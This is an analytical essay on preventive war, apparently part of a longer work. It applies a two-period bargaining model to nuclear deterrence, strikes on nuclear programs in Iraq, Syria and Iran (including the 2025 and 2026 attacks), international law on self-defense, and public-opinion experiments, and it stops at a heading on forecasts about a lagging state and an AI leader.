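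The United States had its best opportunity for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the Soviets had few long-range missiles. The American Prospect (1994) used notes of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy to examine whether American officers planned a first strike for 1963. The notes are ambiguous, and the briefing may have been about a war the Soviet Union started. Either way, an American strike would have had far more targets than the long-range missiles, because the Soviet Union also had bombers and missiles aimed at Western Europe.

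### How retaliation changes the bargain

The two-period model can include this danger as an extra cost. Let r be the chance that the target retaliates with nuclear weapons and N the damage this would do to the attacker, measured in units of the stake. The declining state then attacks only if:

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) − rN > 1

In the original example, where the declining state's chances fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the left side was 1.1 before this change, so the margin in favor of war was 0.1. If retaliation would do damage worth ten times what the two states are fighting over, a 1 percent chance of retaliation removes the whole margin.

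A much larger power shift can't outweigh a moderate risk of retaliation either. The case for attacking is strongest when a state is certain to win today, certain to lose tomorrow, and would suffer no harm from a conventional war. The left side is then 2 − rN, so with N at 10, any chance of retaliation above 10 percent makes peace the better choice. 10 is a low figure for many Cold War disputes, since retaliation would have killed tens of millions of people in a war over something like West Berlin.

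A nuclear arsenal also makes decline less frightening, as it did for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but it doesn't determine which side gives way in a dispute. When war would be disastrous for both sides, each may try to win by convincing the other that it is more willing to risk war. In 1961 the former secretary of state Dean Acheson argued that only American readiness for nuclear war would deter Khrushchev over Berlin.

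### Cuba, and fighting between nuclear states

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best evidence that leaders sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war. Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which would have greatly increased the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. He chose a naval blockade, a safer but still risky option. The US Navy forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. US leaders also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion.

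Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If he meant nuclear war and N is 10, a one-in-three chance carries an expected loss of more than three times the stake, and nothing in the model could justify that risk. He may have thought much more was at stake than Cuba, or expected to be able to stop before nuclear war began. The economist Thomas Schelling described threats that work this way, in which neither side would choose nuclear war but each can take steps that might lead to one by accident.

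Yet leaders in the crisis also showed caution, much as the theory expects. General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles, which were only about 60 percent of the total, according to notes of the meeting. Even the best result would therefore have left nearly half of all the missiles intact. Those figures help explain Kennedy's doubts about a strike, and he ended the crisis with concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev's government also seems to have become more careful. As *Arms Control* recounts, it told the Chinese communists in 1963 that the atomic bomb "does not respect the class principle".

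Nuclear states have also fought each other on a smaller scale. Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in the Korean War. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and by most counts more than a thousand people died. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days. Strategists use the term "stability-instability paradox" for the idea that two sides may feel freer to fight below the nuclear level when each thinks the other will avoid nuclear war. Although none of these conflicts was mainly an attempt to stop a power shift, they show that a country with nuclear weapons can still face a limited attack. The estimate of r therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack. A raid on one facility may carry a far lower risk of nuclear retaliation than an invasion.

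### How much nuclear weapons can explain

Any answer has to rely on wars that did not happen. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin (2019) discusses this as a problem for historians of the nuclear age. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) similarly argues that neither theories nor histories have fully explained American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949 and China had none until October 1964, so fear of the target's own nuclear weapons can't explain why the United States didn't attack either country before then. Fear of conventional retaliation, doubts about whether an attack would work for long, and distaste for starting a war explain more of the restraint. Soviet nuclear weapons may still have mattered indirectly in 1964, because a war with China could have drawn in the Soviet Union. In 1953 and 1969 the target did have some nuclear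 weapons, and the danger of retaliation was one of several reasons not to attack.

After both superpowers had secure nuclear forces, it's much harder to separate the effect of deterrence from everything else that might have kept the peace. The record before 1945 gives a rough upper limit on that effect. If 80 of 100 declining states would have held back without nuclear weapons, then nuclear weapons can have restrained at most the other 20. The declining state started the war in half of Lee's twelve rivalries, so deterrence may account for more of the restraint among states facing their main enemy. If Lee is right that decline is most dangerous when a state has a plan for a quick victory, nuclear deterrence should make the biggest difference in those cases, because even a quick victory over a state with a secure second-strike force could end in nuclear retaliation.

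## Sabotage, limited strikes, sanctions and balancing as substitutes

Governments that decided against a preventive war usually tried to counter their rival in other ways. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but it had just joined a permanent alliance with Western Europe, it more than tripled its military spending between 1950 and 1953, and it organized its allies to withhold strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. A dataset of wars leaves out these measures, so a low count of preventive wars doesn't mean that declining states did nothing about their decline.

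### What the cheaper options can do

A declining state can reduce the expected power shift by arming or finding allies. In the two-period example, a state attacks because its chances of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3, but it would stay at peace if they fell only to 0.4. A buildup or an ally therefore has to make up only a fifth of the expected loss to remove the reason for war. This works best against a slow shift, because armies and alliances take years to build. Arming can also give a rival a reason to fight before the buildup is complete, as Russia's army expansion gave German commanders before 1914.

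Economic denial slows a rival's rise or makes it more expensive. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a civilian nuclear program gives a state more technical capacity to build a bomb, but it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more costly for that state. Such pressure is most likely to replace war if the rival has a lot to lose and can end the pressure on terms it can accept. The 1941 oil embargo on Japan instead helped bring on war, partly because it was destroying Japan's ability to fight and Japan saw no acceptable way to end it.

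Threats can also produce a deal. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes former US defense secretary William Perry as saying the government had been "prepared to risk a war" in 1994 to stop North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006, but the agreement that ended the crisis gained time and avoided a war that might have been very destructive.

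*A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes preventive force short of war as a "third option" for governments that find diplomacy ineffective and war unwise. Such force can also buy time for other pressure to work. In the original example, the fall in power lowers the best settlement the declining state can get in the second period from 0.9 to 0.4, so a strike certain to prevent the fall would be worth 0.5. A strike with an even chance of success would be worth 0.25. If the target can also rebuild halfway through the second period, the value drops to about 0.125, before subtracting the expected harm from retaliation. A limited strike is therefore a good substitute for war mainly when the capability is concentrated in one place, takes a long time to rebuild, and belongs to a state that is unlikely to retaliate.

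### How often states attack nuclear programs

Nuclear programs provide the best evidence on limited strikes because researchers have also collected cases in which governments considered a strike but did not carry it out. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers attacks, and serious consideration of attacks, on the nuclear programs of states without nuclear weapons from 1941 to 2000. It found that both were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state with the program was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

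FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that other researchers reran part of this analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. The estimate is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. A rerun can catch computing errors, but it can't show whether the original study classified the cases correctly.

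In Fuhrmann's review of cases up to 2007, attackers hit the nuclear programs of four countries that had no nuclear weapons: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Governments seriously considered attacking the programs of six others but did not do so: Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China and North Korea. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant and got no encouragement. In the 1980s, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute.

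Many of the attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during World War II. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War. These attacks are evidence that states at war will target a nuclear program, but not that fear of a program leads them to start fighting. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are much better evidence of that.

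Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials worried that other countries would condemn a raid on Kahuta. The discrepancy may be partly because the study looked at plans as well as attacks, and a government can plan an attack but not carry it out for fear of retaliation.

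### Strong attackers and weak targets

In Fearon's model, the size of the power shift needed to cause war does not depend on how strong the two states are at the start. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, instead assumes that fighting a weak opponent brings smaller losses and that leaders dislike risk, with the outcome of a war most uncertain when the two sides are equal. Under these assumptions, Schub finds that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely.

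The two-period model gives a similar result for a different reason. A state that would gain little from fighting today is easier to compensate out of today's stake. If war costs each side 0.1, a state with a 98 percent chance of winning today attacks if it expects its chances to fall below 76 percent. A state with an 80 percent chance attacks only if it expects them to fall below 40 percent, and one with a 60 percent chance never attacks, however large the decline. If we add Schub's assumption about costs and halve them for the war against the weak opponent, the state with a 98 percent chance attacks if it expects its chances to fall below 86 percent.

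In an early version of the study, Schub tested the argument on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programs and 16 capability shifts among major powers. The estimated chance of preventive conflict rose from 16 percent for a pair with fairly equal military spending, such as Egypt and Iraq, to about 37 percent for a very unequal pair, such as the United States and Iraq.

Schub concludes that power transitions between near equals need not be especially dangerous, whereas weak states that seek nuclear weapons are a serious problem. This is nearly the reverse of power transition theory, which predicts war at parity. But most of his cases are nuclear programs, so the result is better evidence about raids on weak states than about war between great powers. He also notes that expected power shifts don't occur at random. A weak state that already fears attack by a much stronger one has more reason to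 want a bomb, so hostility could produce both the program and the conflict.

### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. An Iranian attack the year before had done only minor damage. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no nuclear weapon when the United States bombed its other facilities in 1991.

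It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors monitored it, so Fuhrmann thinks it should have been difficult for Iraq to use the reactor for weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that the raid caused Iraq to begin a secret weapons program but also forced it to take a slower technical route. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, claimed that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the attack. Hamza was not always reliable, but the inspectors who arrived in 1991 found a much larger effort than outsiders had expected.

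The argument that the strike led Iraq to put more money and manpower into its nuclear program is persuasive. But Iraq might eventually have sought a bomb anyway, since Saddam Hussein was fighting a long war with Iran and had other reasons to want one. Israel destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq moved its effort to places they didn't know about, so the raid seems to have removed a near-term worry but made the program harder to monitor.

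Syria's reactor at al Kibar was not yet operating when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to attack it. Bush thought the Air Force could easily destroy the reactor but refused because he expected "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned Israel after the strike, and Syria bulldozed the site instead of retaliating. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so we can't tell whether it would have tried again in peacetime.

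Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility and that neither was close to a bomb. These conditions made a single raid attractive, but they also make the raids look less necessary in hindsight, because the earlier an attacker strikes, the weaker its evidence that the target would ever have built a weapon.

### Sabotage and strikes against Iran

Iran had several nuclear sites by the late 2000s, which made a single decisive raid much harder. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged a role. According to the journalist David Sanger, one American aim was to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant.

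Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, but it replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The sabotage probably delayed the program by a year or so at most. Its larger effect may have been to substitute for an air raid, since Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites for another fifteen years. But economic sanctions and a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's program also help explain why Israel waited. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium close to weapons grade.

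In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined it in bombing nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged site since the attack. By that measure, the damage has lasted longer than many skeptics of such strikes would have expected.

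The strikes also ended most inspections. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have not returned to the bombed sites, and by November 2026 they still could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the agency thinks would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out, because their findings could reveal how well American weapons had worked. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister suspected the agency of wanting this information.

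Losing inspectors makes the problem of hidden programs worse. In the example based on Monteiro and Debs's argument, a strong state attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret program is above one in nine. Regular inspections can keep its suspicion below that level. If a strike drives the inspectors out, the attacker may have less to fear from the sites it knows about but become more willing to attack again on suspicion.

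### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Anadolu's *How the US-Israel war with Iran unfolded over 108 days* (2026) reports nearly 900 strikes in under 12 hours on government buildings, military sites, missile facilities and air defenses. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of senior officials. Iran struck back at Israel and American bases. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil before the war. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closure of the strait among the consequences that might deter an attack.

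Continuous fighting lasted 40 days. A ceasefire in April repeatedly broke down, and a preliminary peace deal in June did not hold either. International Business Times' *Iran War Strikes Escalate as US Hits Qeshm Island* describes renewed American strikes in July and again in November. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that by 4 December the strait was still contested and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. It also reports that President Trump, after months of war, was arguing that the blockade could substitute for further military action and made a deal unnecessary too.

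The conflict was clearly large enough to count as a war, for which the usual threshold is 1,000 battle deaths. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reported in June that more than 3,000 Iranians, about 3,700 people in Lebanon, 26 Israelis and 13 members of the US military had died. It also cited an estimate that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion. Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, had earlier counted at least 7,650 dead in Iran, including 1,030 civilians. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure, but the war would pass the threshold even if that count were several times too high.

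The twelve days of fighting in June 2025 are harder to classify. Iran's government reported roughly 1,000 deaths, but many were civilians, so a researcher counting battle deaths could place the conflict above or below the threshold for a war. Israel also attacked commanders and missile forces, which made the conflict much more than a raid on one facility, so grouping it with the bombing of al Kibar would be misleading.

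Whether the 2026 war was preventive depends on its main motive. Trump has long insisted that its purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, and Kocher classified a war for that purpose as preventive when it was still only a proposal. But Iran's enrichment plants were already in ruins, so a preventive motive would require that American and Israeli leaders expected Iran to recover, perhaps in secret. The choice of targets suggests that they also wanted to break or replace Iran's government, and the country's weakness after 2025 may have made that look easier. Prevention was probably one motive, but the evidence that it was the main one is not yet strong.

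The strikes of 2025 may have contributed to the war by ending inspections and making Iran look vulnerable. Alternatively, they may have failed to settle a conflict that was heading for war anyway. Iran is the one case where the attackers tried sabotage, sanctions, a negotiated deal and limited strikes and still ended up in a large war. Those measures delayed the war by years, and the war has not solved the original problem, since the enriched uranium is still missing.

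### Counting strikes as well as wars

Roughly thirty countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, depending on how researchers define exploring. The table uses that total to compare ways of counting attacks. Each row includes the countries in the rows above it.

| What counts | Countries added | Total | Share of thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large war with the program as a declared reason | Iraq, Iran | 2 | 7% |
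| Strikes outside a war already under way | Syria | 3 | 10% |
| Attacks during a war with other causes | Germany | 4 | 13% |
| Serious plans that no government carried out | Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China, North Korea | 10 | 33% |

Counting limited strikes as well as wars adds only one country, Syria, because Iraq and Iran suffered both. But a forecaster who counted only wars would miss more than half of the attacks. The wars of 2003 and 2026 are two cases. Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 and the 2025 attack on Iran bring the total to five, and the American-led strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 bring it to seven. (The 1993 strike was also punishment for obstructing inspectors, so its motive was mixed.)

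These rates understate the risk for a country with a powerful enemy. Many of the thirty countries, such as Britain, Sweden and Australia, were friendly with the states best able to attack them. The table also leaves out sabotage, because successful covert operations may never become public.

Most of the targets were weaker than their attackers, but not on every measure. Iraq in 1981 had more than three times Israel's population and a larger army, though it was fighting Iran at the time. Iran in 2025 had about nine times as many people as Israel but could not defend its airspace, and it was far weaker than the United States on every measure. None of the targets could stop the attack or respond with nuclear weapons.

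Weaker states have also considered attacking stronger rivals' nuclear sites, with little success. Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984 but did not. After the Osiraq raid, Libya wanted to retaliate against Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but none landed near it.

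## Law, norms and public opinion as restraints

When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favor. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The UN Charter's rules on attacking another country hadn't changed, so they don't stop a powerful government that has decided to attack. They might still deter a government that is undecided, but that effect is much harder to see.

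### Why preemption may be lawful and prevention usually isn't

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. Apart from force authorized by the Security Council, the main exception is self-defense, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 would rule out preemption as well as preventive war. But the United States and other governments hold that customary law, meaning the practices states follow and accept as binding, also lets a state strike first when an attack is imminent.

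The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York State, seized the boat and set it on fire. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later told Britain that it would have to show an instant and overwhelming need for self-defense, "leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". As Schweller notes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, the Nuremberg tribunal applied the same test after the Second World War. It rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing.

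A preventive attack fails Webster's test almost by definition, because a danger that is years away leaves time to deliberate and try other means. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the United States explained its 1981 vote by saying that a country's capacity to injure or even destroy another was not sufficient reason to use force against it. The International Court of Justice later declined to treat merely possessing nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat.

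A state that attacks to avoid a worse bargain later has an even weaker legal case, because losing bargaining power isn't an armed attack on any reading of Article 51.

### The 2002 strategy

The Bush administration tried to loosen the test in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that lawyers had traditionally looked for visible signs of attack, such as armies mobilizing, but that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such warning. It concluded that the concept of an imminent threat had to change, and that the United States should be ready to act even if it didn't know when or where the enemy would strike. The strategy called this preemption, but a threat with no known date is hard to distinguish from the distant threats that motivate preventive war. According to *Preventive War and the Political Costs of War Initiation* (2008),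 the administration recommitted to the preventive option in its 2006 strategy.

Some lawyers defend a looser standard, under which a state may strike if waiting would cause it to lose its last good chance to defend itself. This is reasonable for a terrorist cell that is about to disappear. Applied to power shifts, it would permit nearly any attack, because a declining state can almost always say that its chance is slipping away.

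The administration's official legal argument for invading Iraq was that the country had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. The argument didn't rely on the administration's new doctrine. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government in March 2003 that international law did not recognize the American doctrine if it went further than imminent attacks. Britain joined the invasion anyway and also relied on Security Council resolutions. In both countries, the law seems to have influenced the justification more than the decision to invade.

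### The legal argument over Iran

After the 2025 strikes, the US government claimed in a letter to the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel (United Nations, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2025). It said its objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and stop the threat that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon, which is close to openly stating a preventive aim. Iran replied that the strikes were an act of aggression and argued that Article 51 applies only if an armed attack occurs (United Nations, 2025).

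The American argument was broader when the 2026 war began. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the United States listed the protection of its troops, shipping and allies among its purposes and called the war the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, developed this argument in a statement on 21 April, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence. In his view, the conflict had continued since at least June 2025, so the United States did not need to show that a new attack was coming.

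A footnote to Rubinstein's statement goes much further, arguing that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack by a state like Iran would be before that state had the weapon. That position is very hard to reconcile with what the United States said about Osiraq in 1981, but the statement's main argument doesn't depend on the footnote.

More than 100 American international law experts signed a letter on the strikes on Iran, which Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) dates to 2 April. They called the strikes a clear violation of the UN Charter, arguing that Iran had not attacked and that there was no evidence it was about to (AALEP, *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War*). Finucane (2026) had argued in March, in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, that the attack was unnecessary.

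The longer reply in Just Security makes two strong points against the idea of a continuing conflict. President Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over, and nobody would accept that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was lawful because the two countries had been fighting since 2014. Iran did fire missiles at Israel in 2024, but both barrages followed Israeli attacks, and mediators had expected Iran's talks with the United States to continue the week after the bombing began.

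Rubinstein answers that the ceasefire was never stable and that a state doesn't lose its right to self-defense by trying to negotiate. Both points are fair, but they assume that the original use of force was lawful. The critics have the better case, because if an old conflict were enough to justify an attack, long-standing rivals could attack each other whenever it suited them, and preventive motives tend to be strongest in long rivalries.

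Governments were less inclined to argue about the law. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* summarizes the Security Council's meeting on 28 February 2026, the day the war began. China condemned the use of force, Pakistan called the attacks unwarranted, and Colombia's delegate said no state had the right to attack another to change its government. Russia compared the American claims to those made about Iraq in 2003, though its invasion of Ukraine made it an unconvincing defender of the UN Charter. Britain said it had played no part, and Britain and France criticized Iran's government. The Gulf states condemned Iran for attacking them in response.

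In that summary, only the American and Israeli delegates defend the strikes. But the strikes drew nothing like the unanimous condemnation of 1981, and most speakers' positions matched their countries' alignments fairly closely.

### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

The law might matter less than what voters will tolerate. In 1992 Schweller claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war. He cited survey data on past power shifts and several case studies, including France and the Rhineland, and the United States and the Soviet Union. He found that declining democracies accommodated their challengers, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of government.

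Some evidence suggests that leaders felt constrained. The British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that nothing would have made his defeat at the last election more certain than calling for rearmament against Germany. Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries". But both men were speaking in public, and each had a reason to explain his policy in democratic terms.

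Schweller's claim covers only full-scale wars, not raids like the one on Osiraq. He also argued that democratic opinion and institutions prevent attacks on strong opponents but not on weak ones. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is therefore not a clear counterexample, even if its motive was preventive. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is harder to reconcile with his claim, because Egypt was a serious military rival and two other democracies joined the attack.

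Levy discussed whether democracies fight preventive wars in his presidential address to the International Studies Association, *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008). In a later essay, he judges the claim that they never do "too strong", but finds it plausible that they are less likely to, and wants researchers to test this. Voters may think such wars immoral, and democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. Elections may also shorten leaders' time horizons, which makes war less attractive in the two-period model.

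Levy's weaker version fits the evidence better, partly because declining democracies have had few opportunities to start a war that would contradict Schweller's claim. Suppose ten of them had a real chance to start a preventive war against a strong rival, and authoritarian states attack in 20 percent of such cases. Even if democracies attacked at the same rate, there would be an 11 percent chance that none of the ten did.

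The effect of the kind of government is also hard to separate from other causes. The declining state held back in six of the rivalries on Lee's list. In five of them it was Britain or France, which had elected governments but also attrition strategies, and Lee explains their restraint by the strategies. In the sixth it was Russia, an autocracy. Bismarck's Germany wasn't a democracy either, and Schweller himself mentions that France under Napoleon III stayed out of the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, although the winner was likely to unite much of Germany.

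### How American attitudes changed

Brodie thought Americans would support bold military action only when very angry or very frightened, and that a rival's new weapons would not frighten them enough. Levy cites Silverstone's 2007 book, *Preventive War and American Democracy*, as evidence that such attitudes change. Silverstone argues that in the early Cold War many American leaders saw preventive war as aggression their country should not commit, and that this norm had weakened greatly by the debate over Iraq. The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), published a month before the invasion, describes that debate as the first in which any democracy had so openly discussed and approved a preventive war.

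Polls suggest that Americans still accepted the norm against preventive war in general terms. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports that 66 percent preferred deterrence and 25 percent preferred preventive war in a poll before the Iraq war. In November 2003, 76 percent agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when pollsters described a specific threat, and the paper concludes that Americans have no general norm against it.

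The change between Truman and Bush may also have had more to do with the target than with norms. The Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack, and Iraq could do nothing comparable. Americans in 1950 might have been just as willing to attack a weak country if they had feared its weapons as much as they later feared Iraq's.

### Experiments on striking a nuclear program

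Survey experiments avoid this problem by changing one fact about an invented country and keeping the others the same. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) told 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support a strike on its nuclear sites. In Britain, 34 percent supported a strike if the country was not a democracy and 21 percent if it was. In the United States, the figures were 53 and 42 percent.

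Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought attacking one was more immoral, but they did not expect the strike to be much more expensive or more likely to fail. This is some of the better evidence that moral beliefs affect support for preventive force independently of its expected cost, although seeing a country as less of a threat isn't a moral judgment.

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued in 2025 that the word "democracy" makes people imagine a mostly white country, and that race explains why they are less willing to support attacking one. Tomz and Weeks reanalyzed the evidence in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025) and disagreed. In an earlier survey, people had described the country in their own words, and none of the hundreds of answers Tomz and Weeks coded mentioned skin color. In Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy's experiments, respondents were not significantly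 more willing to attack a country because its population was mostly nonwhite, and democracy still reduced support for an attack when researchers specified race.

These experiments show that voters distinguish between targets. About half of the Americans supported a preventive strike against a non-democracy and about four in ten supported one against a democracy, so the results don't show that voters oppose such strikes. The experiments also don't test the law directly, because the country isn't about to attack in either version.

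Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, came closer to testing the law. They asked 1,000 American internet users which actions by a foreign country would justify the use of force. In most scenarios, the share who thought conventional force was justified was at most three percentage points higher for a nuclear threat than for a conventional one, a difference mostly within the margin of error. This is little support for the idea that ordinary people relax their standards for nuclear threats. But the survey asked about threats from existing arsenals, so it doesn't show whether people think it is justified to attack a country to keep it from getting a bomb.

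UN approval seems to matter more than whether the target is a democracy. It had the larger effect on support for force in a version of the Tomz and Weeks experiment run in Brazil and China. The Forward's *Americans Oppose Iran Attack by 2-1 Margin* describes an older poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed a strike on Iran without Security Council authorization, and 51 percent opposed one even with it. But UN approval also suggests that other countries will share the burden and are less likely to retaliate, so respondents who care only about the burden and risks of war should prefer it too.

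Public opinion did not prevent the recent attacks on Iran. Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz report in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* that only half of Americans supported airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Most expected the strikes to start a wider war, and most thought Congress had to approve them. Trump attacked without its approval in 2025 and 2026. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026) notes that Rubinstein's defense of the war came almost two months after it began, just before a deadline for Congress to authorize it or Trump to end it.

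### Restraint without the law

States often refrained from preventive war before any treaty prohibited it. Just war doctrine once allowed preventive wars, and before 1914 international law did little to stop a government from starting one. Bismarck still twice refused to start one. He objected to the likely consequences, comparing preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. Britain also didn't need a legal reason to let the United States overtake it.

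This shows that modern law isn't necessary for restraint, though it may still have strengthened restraint. Comparing the years before and after 1945 can't show whether it did, because the UN Charter and the atomic bomb arrived within weeks of each other. If great powers have fought fewer preventive wars since then, either could be the reason.

The two-period model suggests where a norm should matter most. Let n be what the declining state expects to lose by breaking the rule, measured in units of the stake. It then attacks only if:

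2pH − pL − (cA + cB) − n > 1

In the original example, the left side is 1.1 without n, so a norm worth slightly more than a tenth of the stake prevents the war. If the state's chances of winning will instead fall from 0.9 to 0.2, the left side is 1.4 without n, and the norm has to be worth slightly more than four-tenths of the stake. Norms should therefore matter mostly in close decisions, where a historian can most easily find another reason the state held back.

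Part of n consists of practical penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of an ally. A leader who cares nothing for the law may still obey it because other governments will punish a violation. The norm is still restraining that leader if those governments would punish the violation because they believe in the rule, but not if they would do it simply because they dislike the attacker.

### Telling a norm from a cost

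The best historical evidence that law or norms restrain attacks would be a leader who expected an attack to succeed with few losses but privately rejected it as wrong or illegal. Such cases are rare in the record. During the Cuban missile crisis, Attorney General Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise air strike would be like Pearl Harbor. But President Kennedy's military advisers also told him that a strike would miss some of the missiles, so he had both moral and practical reasons to refuse.

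Historians could also check whether officials who called an attack immoral kept saying so once it looked easy. If they stopped, the expected difficulty of war was probably the main restraint. Continued objections would be evidence of a norm. The American debates of the early 1950s are one place to look, because rearmament improved the military outlook within about two years.

Governments sometimes also accept a military disadvantage to follow the rules, such as losing surprise by seeking authorization first. The United States gave Iraq months of warning by going to the Security Council in 2002. But it wanted allies as well as legal cover, so even this case is ambiguous evidence that law restrains governments.

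Experiments could better separate the effect of a strike's legality from that of its expected burden by varying the two independently. Researchers would have to tell everyone how many soldiers would die, whether the target would retaliate and how much allies would contribute, and then tell only half of them that the strike was illegal. If support were 15 points lower in that half, the expected burden could not easily explain the difference. If the gap disappeared once people knew these details, UN approval would seem to matter mainly as a sign that a war will be less of a burden. Officials and military officers would be the most useful people to survey, since voters seldom get to decide before a strike begins.

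## Forecasts that a lagging state would attack the AI leader

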